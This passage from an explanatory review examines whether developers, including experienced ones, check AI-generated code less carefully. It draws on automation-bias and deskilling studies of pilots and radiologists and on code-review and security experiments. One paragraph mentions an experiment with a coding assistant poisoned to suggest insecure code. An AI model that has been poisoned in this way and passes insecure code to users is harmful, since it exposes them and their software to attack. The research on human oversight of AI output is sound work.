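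An experiment on a different flaw separates these two problems fairly well. Developers reviewed code that didn't properly check its input, which could let an attacker do harm. Many who missed the vulnerability found it after being warned it was there, so they presumably had the knowledge and hadn't applied it. But 60 participants still didn't find it. Some may have given up early, but many probably didn't recognise the flaw when they read it.

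The detection rate for a given flaw, the *d* of the earlier formula, can be split in the same way:

*d* = *a* × *k*,

where *a* is the chance that a reviewer properly examines the place where the flaw is, and *k* is the chance that she recognises it if she does. Complacency lowers *a*. Security training and experience with similar flaws raise *k*. General programming experience may do something for both, since a person who reads code fluently can cover more of it in an hour, but the evidence that it does much for *k* is thin.

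To use invented numbers, suppose a specialist recognises 80 percent of the flaws she examines and a generalist recognises 20 percent. If both examine nine-tenths of the places that matter, the specialist finds 72 percent of the flaws and the generalist 18 percent. Now suppose the model's good record leads the specialist to examine only a fifth of those places. She still recognises 80 percent of the flaws she examines, but she finds only 16 percent of the total, slightly fewer than the careful generalist.

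The same loss of attention also reduces a specialist's detection more than a generalist's. Each ten-point drop in *a* lowered hers by eight points and the generalist's by only two. A company therefore wastes its one authentication expert's skill if it sends her forty routine changes a day and lets her skim the login library among them. It would do better to have her read the library slowly and give the routine changes to someone else.

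This helps explain why experience protected the radiologists better than it seems to protect developers. Fifteen years of reading mammograms raises *k* for mammograms. The equivalent for the login library would be fifteen years of work on authentication, and a job title such as "senior engineer" doesn't show whether someone has that. But the NHS readers had the right kind of experience and still caught far fewer of the cancers that the AI missed.

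### Does the skill last?

Specialists learned to recognise flaws partly by writing code, and many now write much less of it. The best available comparison is with pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, about 73 percent of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and steers it from one point of the route to the next.

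The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised without either the autopilot or the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls. Their navigation was worse. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it. When they had to do it, 15 could tune the equipment correctly, but only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. The pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next.

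The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the crew.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

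Nearly every pilot noticed that something was odd, but the difficulty was in working out what it meant and acting on it in time. In the altimeter failure, all five pilots who didn't check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude. So did seven of the eleven who did check, though some may have checked too late.

The airspeed failure is the one most like reviewing generated code. A blocked sensor system made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong in the same way, so the pilots could not detect the error by comparing displays. A reviewer has the same problem when she checks the login library against tests and a description generated by the same model. She needs an independent source, such as the specification for the token format or her own memory of how such a library should work, and deskilling would weaken that memory.

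Pilots who had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better in any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar faults. If so, practice, like experience, helps mostly with familiar problems.

The study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them on these tasks earlier in their careers and there was no comparison group that had kept navigating by hand. The pilots said they had trained thoroughly in navigation, so loss is a likely explanation, but some may never have been very good at it. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that did measure skill loss. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still handled the controls well, but their recall of procedures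 and similar mental skills had declined significantly. However, they had stopped flying altogether, whereas an airline pilot flies every week while automation handles much of the mental work.

Supervising automation might be enough to preserve a skill if the supervisor follows along closely. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. More mind wandering was correlated with more navigation errors (0.56) and more repeated stall warnings in the airspeed failure (0.76). They take this to mean that pilots who stop following the automation's work lose the ability to do it themselves. But the study had 16 pilots, and the results could also mean that pilots who are weaker at navigation find it harder to stay interested.

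Writing a loop or calling a familiar function may be a bit like handling a plane's controls, while working out where a token could travel and who might misuse it may be more like navigation. If the comparison holds, a senior engineer could still read code fluently long after she had become slow to spot what is wrong with it, and her fluency would hide the loss from her and her colleagues. But this is an inference from pilots. Farrag reports that Joyner and colleagues' warning about unnoticed deskilling also builds on aviation research, including this same study.

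Farrag cites Joyner and colleagues and a 2026 study by Anthropic, the AI company, for "measurable skill atrophy" among novice developers. For senior developers, Farrag's concern is the time they spend checking AI output, which can cancel out the time it saves. A novice who lets a model write her token code may never learn how to check a token, which is different from losing a skill she already had. The novice findings therefore don't show whether the engineer who approved the login library has forgotten anything. They matter more for whoever takes over that engineer's reviews in ten years, who may have read many login libraries without ever writing one.

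## Do experienced developers inspect generated code less carefully?

Researchers have studied developers directly, as well as pilots and radiologists, whose behavior can only suggest how engineers might behave. An ideal experiment would ask experienced professionals to check both generated code and a colleague's code, each with known vulnerabilities, and record how closely they read and what they found. The experiments so far each do part of this, and the ones that measured attention most closely used students or volunteers rather than senior engineers.

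### Eye movements and insecure code

Al Madi (2022), in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, tracked the eyes of 21 computer science students as they programmed a text version of Minesweeper in Python. Each student spent 20 minutes working with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, and another 20 minutes with a human partner, typing for half of that time and watching the partner type for the other half. The students had between one and eight years of programming experience, and some had done professional internships. The eye-tracking analysis included only 15 students because some recordings were too poor to use.

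The students looked at each element of the code, such as a name or a bracket, for an average of 585 milliseconds when they used Copilot, 664 when they watched a partner, and 696 when they typed the code themselves. Watching a partner is the fairer comparison because the students didn't write the code in either case, and their average was 12 percent lower with Copilot. Programmers who rated samples without knowing their origin found Copilot's code about as readable as the rest, so the students probably didn't spend less time on it just because it was easier to read.

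This is direct evidence of reduced inspection, but the larger amount of code may explain part of the reduction. For every 19 lines produced in the Copilot sessions, the same amount of time yielded 15 when the student watched and 11 when the student typed, so the same amount of reading had to cover more text. Al Madi didn't count missed bugs, so the experiment can't show whether the students read too little. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) cites other observational research in which reviewers of AI-generated code tended to scan its overall structure rather than examine the details.

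*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) examined code that 47 students and professionals wrote for security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Misplaced confidence could well make someone stop checking too early. But the finished code doesn't show whether participants did that or read every line and didn't recognise the flaws.

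Other early experiments found smaller effects. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that Sandoval and colleagues found only about 10 percent more security bugs when people wrote C code with AI suggestions. Their 58 participants were students programming a shopping list, whereas Perry and colleagues chose tasks in which security mattered throughout. Both teams used models from OpenAI's early Codex family, which were far weaker than the agents developers use now, so the rates of insecure code in these experiments are a poor guide to current tools. Participants had also only just started using these clumsy assistants and had no long record of success with them that could make them complacent.

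Professionals can also accept bad suggestions. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann et al., 2026) describes a laboratory experiment by Oh and colleagues with 30 professional developers. Some used an assistant that had been "poisoned" to suggest insecure code, which made them more likely to write insecure code. These were commission errors, but it is unclear from the result whether the developers read the suggestions carelessly or read them carefully and believed them.

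### A login system written with Gemini

In their own experiment, Jost and colleagues hired 159 developers through the freelancing site Upwork. Their development experience ranged from one year to 40, with an average of 6.5. Each had to program part of a web application in Python, including user registration and login, and all knew they should pay attention to security. One group used no AI, another used only the free version of Google's Gemini, and the rest used only the paid version.

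The researchers scored the 138 solutions that worked, giving one point for each of five common security problems that a solution avoided. The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, and the differences were not statistically significant. Gemini seemed to help most with password storage, which was insecure in about 40 percent of the solutions written without AI and 19 percent of those written with it. It made almost no difference to cross-site request forgery, which about 95 percent of all solutions allowed.

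Developers with more years of programming experience wrote more secure code, but the correlation was only 0.20, so experience accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in scores. These developers may write safer code with or without Gemini, so the result doesn't show that they were better at checking its work. The analysis didn't test whether experience mattered more when developers used AI.

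The results for security experience are stranger. Jost and colleagues counted people as experienced if they had taken a security course, built security measures, studied security in their spare time or worked in the field.

| Average security score (out of 5) | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security experience | 1.80 | 2.12 | 2.68 |
| Security experience | 1.81 | 2.04 | 2.00 |

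The last column is weak evidence of complacency among developers with security experience, mainly because the researchers saw only the code that people submitted and couldn't tell who had checked what. Jost and colleagues suggest that confidence in their own security skills may have led some of these developers to pay less attention, but the overall effect of security experience was not statistically significant. The paper gives *p*-values of 0.058 and 0.151 for it in different places, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paid Gemini group was also small, with only 19 people without security experience and 31 with it.

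In their follow-up survey, one developer reported noticing that Gemini's first version of the registration code stored passwords as plain text. Another trusted Gemini's code because they didn't know enough about security to judge it. On average, developers in all three groups rated the security of their solutions between 5.2 and 5.5 out of 7, although a typical solution avoided only about two of the five problems. The developers who worked without AI were nearly as overconfident as the others, so confidence in insecure code doesn't by itself show that someone trusted AI too much.

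### A flaw that more senior developers missed

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software developers about security and AI, then observed 14 of them doing a programming task with Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The developers thought aloud, and the researchers recorded their prompts and edits. None of the instructions mentioned security.

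One task was to write the part of a web application that updates a user's profile. In one session, the agent's code took the user's identity from the request instead of from the record of who had logged in, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. Like the login library with the missing check, the code worked correctly for honest users. A developer with about a year and a half of experience spotted the problem immediately, explaining that "any user can update the profile" because the agent had left out the check.

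Bappy and colleagues report that more senior participants missed this flaw. Three of the others who did the same task had four or five years of experience, and none of them caught a security problem that the instructions hadn't mentioned. But an agent can write different code each time, so they may not all have faced exactly the same flaw.

Only one other participant found an unstated security problem, and he did it by asking the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent's answer described attacks that overload a server, which he admitted he hadn't thought of. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. According to most of the paper, nobody mentioned security in their first prompt, but one passage gives the number who left it out as 12.

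Bappy and colleagues conclude that experience did not reliably predict security performance, and that specific knowledge and habits mattered more. But only two of the 14 participants succeeded, so the researchers could easily have missed a strong effect of experience. No participant had more than five years of experience, so the results also can't show how an engineer with fifteen would perform.

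The sessions show experienced people failing to check for security, which a survey can't, but they don't show that AI was the reason. Braz and Bacchelli found that few developers mentioned security even when describing ordinary code review, and Bappy and colleagues didn't watch anyone review a colleague's code for comparison. The stakes were also low. One developer with four years of experience was satisfied with the agent's work in the session but said it wouldn't satisfy him in his actual job.

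The interviews come closer to describing complacency. A machine learning engineer with four years of experience said, "I become lazy with AI tools", and that he would overlook things and not read line by line. Participants also tended to trust routine code and security-critical code about equally. If that trust determines how carefully they read, they would check a login library about as carefully as a script that formats a report.

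Bappy and colleagues cite a more controlled experiment by Serafini and colleagues, in which ChatGPT's answers had been manipulated. Developers were careless here too, often trusting insecure advice, such as using the outdated MD5 method to protect data, without verifying it properly.

### Plenty of checks in the wrong place

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Zhou and colleagues examined 2,013 actions by programmers working with AI models and sorted them by type of bias. One type was "relying on tools without evaluation." According to Farrag, the researchers judged 48.8 percent of the actions to be biased in some way.

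The researchers also counted choosing the simpler path, sticking too closely to the first information one sees, and preferring one's own work, so that figure is not the share of code that programmers accepted unread. Preferring one's own work could make a programmer reject good generated code, so a high total can reflect too much trust in some actions and too little in others.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how people check generated code in much more detail. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35 worked on six short Python tasks with a coding agent whose output the experimenters controlled. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed them but contained a hidden bug. Participants knew in advance that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own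 examples and question the agent.

One hidden bug was in a program that adds up a gym member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden bugs for which the researchers had results, or 39 percent. They had hardly been idle, though. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the automatic checks, and the failures came at later steps:

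| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the bug | 35 |
| Recognised the bug from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two bugs in other ways. In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. One participant ran the tests and, when both passed, assumed the solution was correct.

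These numbers roughly estimate the two parts of the detection rate, *a* (examining the right place) and *k* (recognising the flaw there). Participants produced revealing evidence in 49 percent of cases, and recognised the bug in 86 percent of those. Most of the missed bugs were therefore missed because participants never produced the evidence that would have revealed them. But *a* also depends on knowledge, so a low value needn't mean a lack of effort. To think of testing a charge against an equal refund, for example, a person has to suspect that refunds might go wrong.

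Programmers who rated their Python skills higher fixed more of the hidden bugs. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. There were only seven advanced programmers, with two hidden bugs each, so they fixed eight of 14. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These were ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, and the researchers recruited people with at least basic Python skills, not professional engineers.

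Participants usually seemed unaware that they had missed the bug. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the bug and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. The successful sessions also had longer pauses in typing, perhaps because people were reading or thinking.

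Eye movements were a poor guide to debugging success. In the pooled results, people's eyes stopped on fewer points per minute when they fixed the bug. But when the researchers compared sessions by the same person, their eyes stopped on more points per minute in the successful ones. This is a reason for some caution about Al Madi's result too, since less looking doesn't always mean worse checking.

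In the most suggestive result, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden bugs that came in the task right after the agent visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. After the correct task, their checking was also more likely to stay generic or stop before they understood what they had found. A single success seems to have made them less vigilant, as the theory of complacency would predict. But the 11 cases came from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

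Participants also improved after seeing their results halfway through. They fixed 28 percent of hidden bugs in the first half and 51 percent in the second. They were no more likely to check in the second half, but when they did, they recognised the bug more often. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about suggested "there might be a trap".

### Do senior developers say they check more?

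Surveys are more reassuring about experienced developers. Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya questioned 105 people between May and July 2024 for *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI* (2025). Thirty-one percent had at least six years of experience, and about half were not professional developers. Sixty-one percent said they were more cautious about deploying generated code than their own, and 44 percent said they spent more time reviewing it for security.

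The more experienced respondents trusted generated code less and often thought that AI made their work less secure. Among those with more than ten years of experience, 70 percent rated themselves as advanced in secure coding without AI, but only 10 percent did when using AI, and half rated themselves as beginners when using it. Every percentage for this group is a multiple of ten, so the group may have had only ten people.

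Senior developers' distrust didn't clearly lead to extra review. 39 percent of them said they spent more time on security reviews of generated code, compared with 47 percent of juniors. The difference between experience levels was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The answers are also hard to interpret because a senior engineer who already reviews everything carefully has no reason to report spending more time than usual.

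Fawzy and colleagues asked more directly how often people check generated code. They surveyed 162 people who practise "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and judging the result mainly by running it. Respondents were divided equally among professional developers, novices and people with no programming background. About 45 percent of the professionals said they always check generated code before using it. The only respondents who said they never check had no programming background.

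More than half of the professionals didn't claim to check the generated code every time. They may not represent professionals in general, since the researchers deliberately recruited people who vibe code. Not checking would also be reasonable for many throwaway projects. The three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, and professionals were no more sceptical than the rest. All three tended to agree that the code could look right and still behave incorrectly.

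When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for people's habits, being in the professional group no longer predicted how often they checked generated code. The number of hours a week they spent coding without AI did. Each step up the scale of hours went with 15 percent higher odds of reporting more frequent checking. Perhaps writing code by hand maintains the habit of reading it, or the skill. It is just as possible that careful people prefer to write more of their own code. If the habit does come from practice, a senior engineer who now leaves nearly all her coding to an agent can't assume she will keep checking just because of her job title.

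Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked instead how much independence developers would give an AI. They sorted 1,535 written responses from 448 Microsoft developers on a five-point scale. In 74 percent of the responses, the developer would at most let an AI do the work subject to a person's approval. In 16 percent, the developer would let the AI decide and act with minimal human involvement.

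Years of software experience did not predict how much independence developers would accept from AI tools, but those with more experience of the tools accepted more. They may have become too comfortable or learned what the tools do well. People who were already keen on AI may also have used it more. Developers accepted more independence in testing, code review and security work than in writing code, though they typically wanted the final say. If a team handed over both kinds of work, AI would do much of the checking on AI-written code.

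Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let an AI produce the work at all. One pointed out that approving a change "puts my name on it", though requiring a person to approve the agent's work does not ensure that they will read it. Similarly, pilots in Mosier and colleagues' simulator who felt accountable double-checked more, but nobody observed whether the accountable developers checked anything. The developers were also describing what they wanted over the next one to three years.

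### Does distrust lead to checking?

All of these surveys depend on people knowing their own habits. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this by comparing participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked with records of what they did. When participants rated their checking on a task as more thorough than usual for them, they had generally spent longer on the task and run the code more often. But participants who gave themselves high ratings overall were not measurably more thorough than those who gave themselves low ones.

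A developer who says in a survey that she spends longer reviewing generated code than her own may well be right, because she is comparing herself with herself. Survey comparisons between seniors and juniors are much weaker, since one group may judge itself more harshly. The groups themselves can also be unreliable. Fawzy and colleagues asked 96 of their participants about their experience level twice, four weeks apart, and 25 put themselves in a different group the second time.

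Developers' stated distrust of AI is weaker evidence of how they behave than their claims to have checked its code. Most of the developers whom Bappy and colleagues interviewed rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10, and several said they treated it like a junior colleague whose work needs review. Many could name common vulnerabilities. But when they then used the agent, they didn't ask for secure code, and most didn't look for security problems afterwards. They may have been sincere about the need for review but not thought of security while trying to get a profile page working.

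Developers who trust generated code may still check it. In the survey that followed the Gemini experiment, 41 developers said they trusted its suggestions because they could verify them with their own knowledge or other sources. Another common answer, from 24 developers, was that they verified the suggestions because they didn't trust them. How much these developers trusted Gemini was therefore a poor indicator of whether they checked its code.

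The best evidence that suspicion changes what developers do, and not just what they say, comes from Perry and colleagues' experiment. As Jost and colleagues describe it, participants with security experience were less likely to trust the assistant's output and less likely to copy it. But declining to copy a suggestion doesn't show that they checked it, and the developers with security experience in the Gemini experiment didn't produce more secure code.

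Developers can also be aware that they aren't checking generated code. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one user of coding agents acknowledged not evaluating the agents' work and called it "more of a discipline problem". That person would learn nothing new from being told that generated code is unreliable.

### Which results measure checking?

| Work | Participants | What the researchers had to go on |
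|---|---|---|
| Al Madi | 21 students, 15 with usable eye data | Checking: time spent looking at code |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with basic to advanced Python skills | Checking and outcomes: tests, edits and bugs fixed |
| Bappy and colleagues | 15 professionals with 1 to 5 years' experience | Checking and outcomes in 14 observed sessions, plus interviews |
| *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* | Programmers working with AI models | Behaviour: actions sorted by type of bias |
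| Perry and colleagues | 47 students and professionals | Mainly outcomes: security of the code and belief in it |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers, 6.5 years' experience on average | Outcomes: security of the submitted code, plus a survey |
| Kudriavtseva and colleagues | 105 people, 31 percent with at least 6 years' experience | Self-report |
| Fawzy and colleagues | 162 people, 54 of them professionals | Self-report |
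| Choudhuri and colleagues | 448 Microsoft developers | Self-report: how much independence they would allow |

Of these researchers, only Al Madi compared how closely people inspected generated code and human code, and the participants were students. Dissanayake and colleagues found that checking got worse after one success, but they studied only a handful of volunteers. Neither result is enough to conclude that experienced developers are complacent. The professionals whom Bappy and colleagues watched missed vulnerabilities, but they might have missed the same ones in a colleague's code.

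## Why are flaws in core components hard to see?

Some vulnerabilities are hard to see no matter who wrote the code. The flaw may be a missing line, or it may lie in how two parts interact when each works properly on its own. The tests may not check whether the code blocks what it is supposed to forbid. Anyone who didn't write the code also has to work out what it was meant to do. Core components are exposed to all four problems, partly because other teams use them in ways their developers never see.

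### Missing checks

A flaw in a core component can be hard to see when it is a missing check rather than a wrong line. For example, a function that sends customers their invoices might take an invoice number, find that invoice in the database, turn it into a PDF and return it, without checking that the invoice belongs to the person asking. A customer who changes 1041 to 1042 in the web address would then get someone else's invoice. Every line works correctly, so a reviewer will only find the flaw if she thinks to look for an ownership check.

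*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a warning helped only some reviewers find a flaw. The experiment compared a missing check that leaves a visible sign with one that doesn't. The researchers asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review a change to a Java program for managing employees' vacations. They didn't mention security. Some participants reviewed code that built a database query by joining an unchecked employee ID to text, which allowed SQL injection. The others reviewed code that accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number.

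The warning came after the first review and didn't say what kind of vulnerability the code contained.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Both flaws arise because the program uses input without checking that it is safe. But SQL injection is easy to recognise in code, as a query built from pieces of text, and many who found it called it common and easy to notice. It is also famous enough to appear in textbooks and a webcomic, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference is due to visibility and how much to fame.

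These figures give another rough estimate of *a*, the share of people who examined the right place, and *k*, the share of those who recognised the flaw there. If the warning made everyone examine the right place, *k* is the share who had found the flaw by the end, 81 percent for SQL injection and 32 percent for the unchecked quantity. The first-review results then imply that *a* was 80 percent for SQL injection and 67 percent for the unchecked quantity. If so, most of the difference between the two flaws was in recognition. But the warning didn't say where to look, so some people may have examined the wrong place twice. Eight mentions among the explanations for missing the unchecked quantity came from people who had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

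People who reviewed code more often, or who actively considered vulnerabilities when writing code, were more likely to find the flaw in the first review. Years of professional experience made no significant difference.

### Tests of what should work

A website emails a link to a user who has forgotten her password. The developer's test requests a link, follows it, sets a new password and logs in. The test passes, but it would also pass if the link never expired, in which case anyone who found the email a year later could take over the account.

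Tests like this one show that permitted behaviour works, but there is usually much more forbidden behaviour to try. If a program has four kinds of user and 30 possible actions, there are 120 combinations, of which perhaps 40 are allowed. A developer who tests every allowed combination writes 40 tests and tries none of the other 80. The login library's tests tried some forbidden tokens, but nobody had thought to try a genuine token from the wrong application.

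Developers often measure tests by coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during testing. Coverage only counts lines that exist, so a login library that is missing a check could still score 100 percent.

*Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots* (Ivory, Towse and colleagues, 2026) connects this gap with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who believes her code works may be less motivated or less able to test the unusual cases where vulnerabilities often lie.

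Reviewers seem to know that passing tests aren't enough. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. For AI-authored ones, 55.2 percent counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5 percent for human-authored ones, and they relied less on test coverage. These answers describe what reviewers think they need, and the researchers did not observe any reviews.

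### Correct parts that fail together

A company's website has a cache that saves each page under its web address and gives the saved copy to the next person who requests that address. The site also has an account page that shows the bank details of whoever is logged in, at the same address for every user. The cache works correctly for pages that look the same to everyone, and the account page works correctly without a cache. But when a developer connects them, the second visitor sees the first visitor's bank details.

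Reviewing components one at a time can miss flaws in how they interact. Someone reviewing a cache doesn't see the account page, for example, and the page's reviewer may not know that the cache exists. The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs, and reviewing each component carefully on its own could leave every pair unexamined. Many of those pairs will never interact, but a core component interacts with many others.

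### Hazards behind an interface

Programmers use a component through its application programming interface (API), the set of functions it offers to other code, and seldom read the code behind it. In *API Blindspots*, Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when one of those functions has a hidden hazard. They gave 109 Java developers, 70 professionals and 39 students, six short puzzles about what a piece of code would do. Four of the puzzles used a function with a hazard that developers are known to overlook, and the other two didn't. The researchers didn't reveal their interest in security.

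In one puzzle, a function called `setDate` changes the date on a server. It takes the new date as text and passes it to the Windows command line without checking it. If a user enters "10-12-2015 && shutdown /s", the server changes its date and then shuts down. Participants had to choose among five statements about the function, and the correct one was that it might do more than change the date.

A hidden hazard in a puzzle multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.44. For example, if 70 percent of developers could solve a harmless puzzle, about 51 percent would solve a hazardous one. Developers didn't find the hazardous puzzles harder, less clear or less familiar, and they were about as confident in their answers, so they had no feeling of difficulty that would have made them slow down.

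Developers also answered indirect questions about security in the hazardous puzzles and questions about ordinary function in the harmless ones, so part of the effect may come from security questions being harder. But the result has held up in new samples. Brun, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, found a stronger effect with 129 Python developers and 22 new puzzles. Ivory and colleagues gave eight of the Python puzzles to 37 freelancers, whose odds of answering correctly were 0.28 times as high on the hazardous puzzles as on the harmless ones. Only two of the eight puzzles were harmless, so that figure depends heavily on how easy those two were.

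Experience did not predict success in any of the three studies. However, the Java study's estimate for years of programming was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. Ivory and colleagues' analysis favoured no effect of experience or security knowledge over an effect too small to detect. But 78 percent of their freelancers got full marks on a short reasoning test, compared with 17 percent of an earlier sample, and the researchers suspect that some used AI. If they also used it on the puzzles, their scores are weak evidence about human experience. The Java developers and the freelancers averaged only about six years of programming, so engineers with fifteen or twenty years might do better. Brun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that having one experienced developer review all production code is not enough.

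These results matter to the payroll team because it uses the login library only through its interface. Suppose the library did offer the missing check, but as an optional setting in a function called `verify_token`. The team passes in a token without turning on the setting and gets back "valid". The library works as documented and the team's code looks normal, but the check never runs. The name `verify_token` is even more reassuring than `strcpy`, the name of a standard function that copies text without checking whether it fits. Oliveira and colleagues quote a developer from an earlier study on `strcpy`: "It's not called unsafe_strcpy() or anything".

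The payroll team may also be worse off than the participants in these experiments. The hazards in the experiments came from vulnerability databases, coding guidelines and developer forums, so a cautious programmer could have looked them up. The team can't look up the hazards of a library that a model generated last month, because nobody has written about them yet.

### Working out what the author meant

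Flaws in core components can be hard to see because the same code can be sensible in one place and a vulnerability in another, so a reviewer can't judge it without knowing what the author intended. For example, a program might ask a permissions service whether a user may open a page, and let the user in if the service doesn't answer within two seconds. This is sensible for a lunch menu, which should stay available when the service is slow. But if the same code protects the payroll page, an attacker who can overload the service can read everyone's salary.

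Generated code may have no author who can explain what it was meant to do, so the reviewer has to infer the intent from the code itself and risks mistaking a flaw for intended behaviour. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to help analyse a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads by practitioners. They propose, as a claim for others to test, that lost intent makes reviewers slower and also makes them miss more, even when they try hard, because they have nothing to compare the code with.

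In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Diomidis Spinellis (2026) adds that reviewers can easily overestimate their understanding. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand must understand it first, or the change probably won't work, but a reviewer can approve a generated change that has passed its tests without understanding it. He connects this with the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand a device such as a can opener until they have to explain how it works. The engineer who approved the login library in twenty minutes never had to explain how the library worked.

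Reviewing a colleague's code has the same weakness, because the tests pass whether or not the reviewer understands the change. But the colleague had to understand the change to write it, and with generated code there is no assurance that anyone did.

### Do generated errors look more plausible?

Spinellis also argues that errors in generated code are harder to catch. People make mistakes for many reasons, such as forgetting a step, misreading a specification or being overconfident, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can often catch these mistakes. A language model produces code by generating likely next pieces of text, so its code looks plausible even when it is wrong. Automation bias then makes people check it less.

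Older research partly supports this. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) examined bugs and their fixes in ten Java projects and found that buggy code tended to be harder for a statistical language model to predict. Inspecting the least predictable lines was about as efficient a way to find bugs as using some well-known bug-finding tools. This suggests that human errors are often slightly unusual statistically, and a model that favours likely text might make errors that are harder to detect this way. However, a statistically unusual line doesn't necessarily look unusual to a person.

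Practitioners make the same complaint. Agarwal and colleagues quote one who says that senior developers are "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". Again, the researchers treat the link between polished code and shallow reading as a hypothesis to test.

There are good reasons to doubt that generated errors are harder to spot than human ones. People wrote the Java puzzles and the vacation program by hand, and 79 percent of reviewers still missed the unchecked quantity the first time. Models also repeat human mistakes. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) had seven models complete code in bug-prone places, and 44 percent of the bugs they produced were identical to historical ones, so those bugs can't look more plausible than human bugs. However, the test may have encouraged such repeats, and the models are now old. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments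 in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one earlier finding that generated code shares common mistakes with human code and another that it has ten bug patterns of its own.

Generated code isn't always polished. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, readability problems were more than three times as common in pull requests co-authored by AI, and formatting problems nearly three times as common. These problems slow reviewers down, but they should also make reviewers less inclined to trust the code on sight.

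Flaws in generated code can be easier to spot when the code is simple. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, described by Rahman and colleagues, developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples and found that the generated ones were generally simpler and more repetitive, though they also contained more high-risk vulnerabilities.

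Repetitive code can make a missing check easier to spot. If eleven functions begin by checking the user's permission and the twelfth doesn't, a reviewer who puts them side by side will see the gap. If twelve people had written them in twelve styles, she would have to search each one for the check. But PentesterLab's *How AI-Generated Code Is Changing Secure Code Review* (2025) warns that two almost identical functions can differ greatly in security. Someone who has read eleven good ones may only skim the twelfth. A uniform style probably helps a reviewer who compares functions, but it makes skimming riskier.

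### Plausible or just unfamiliar?

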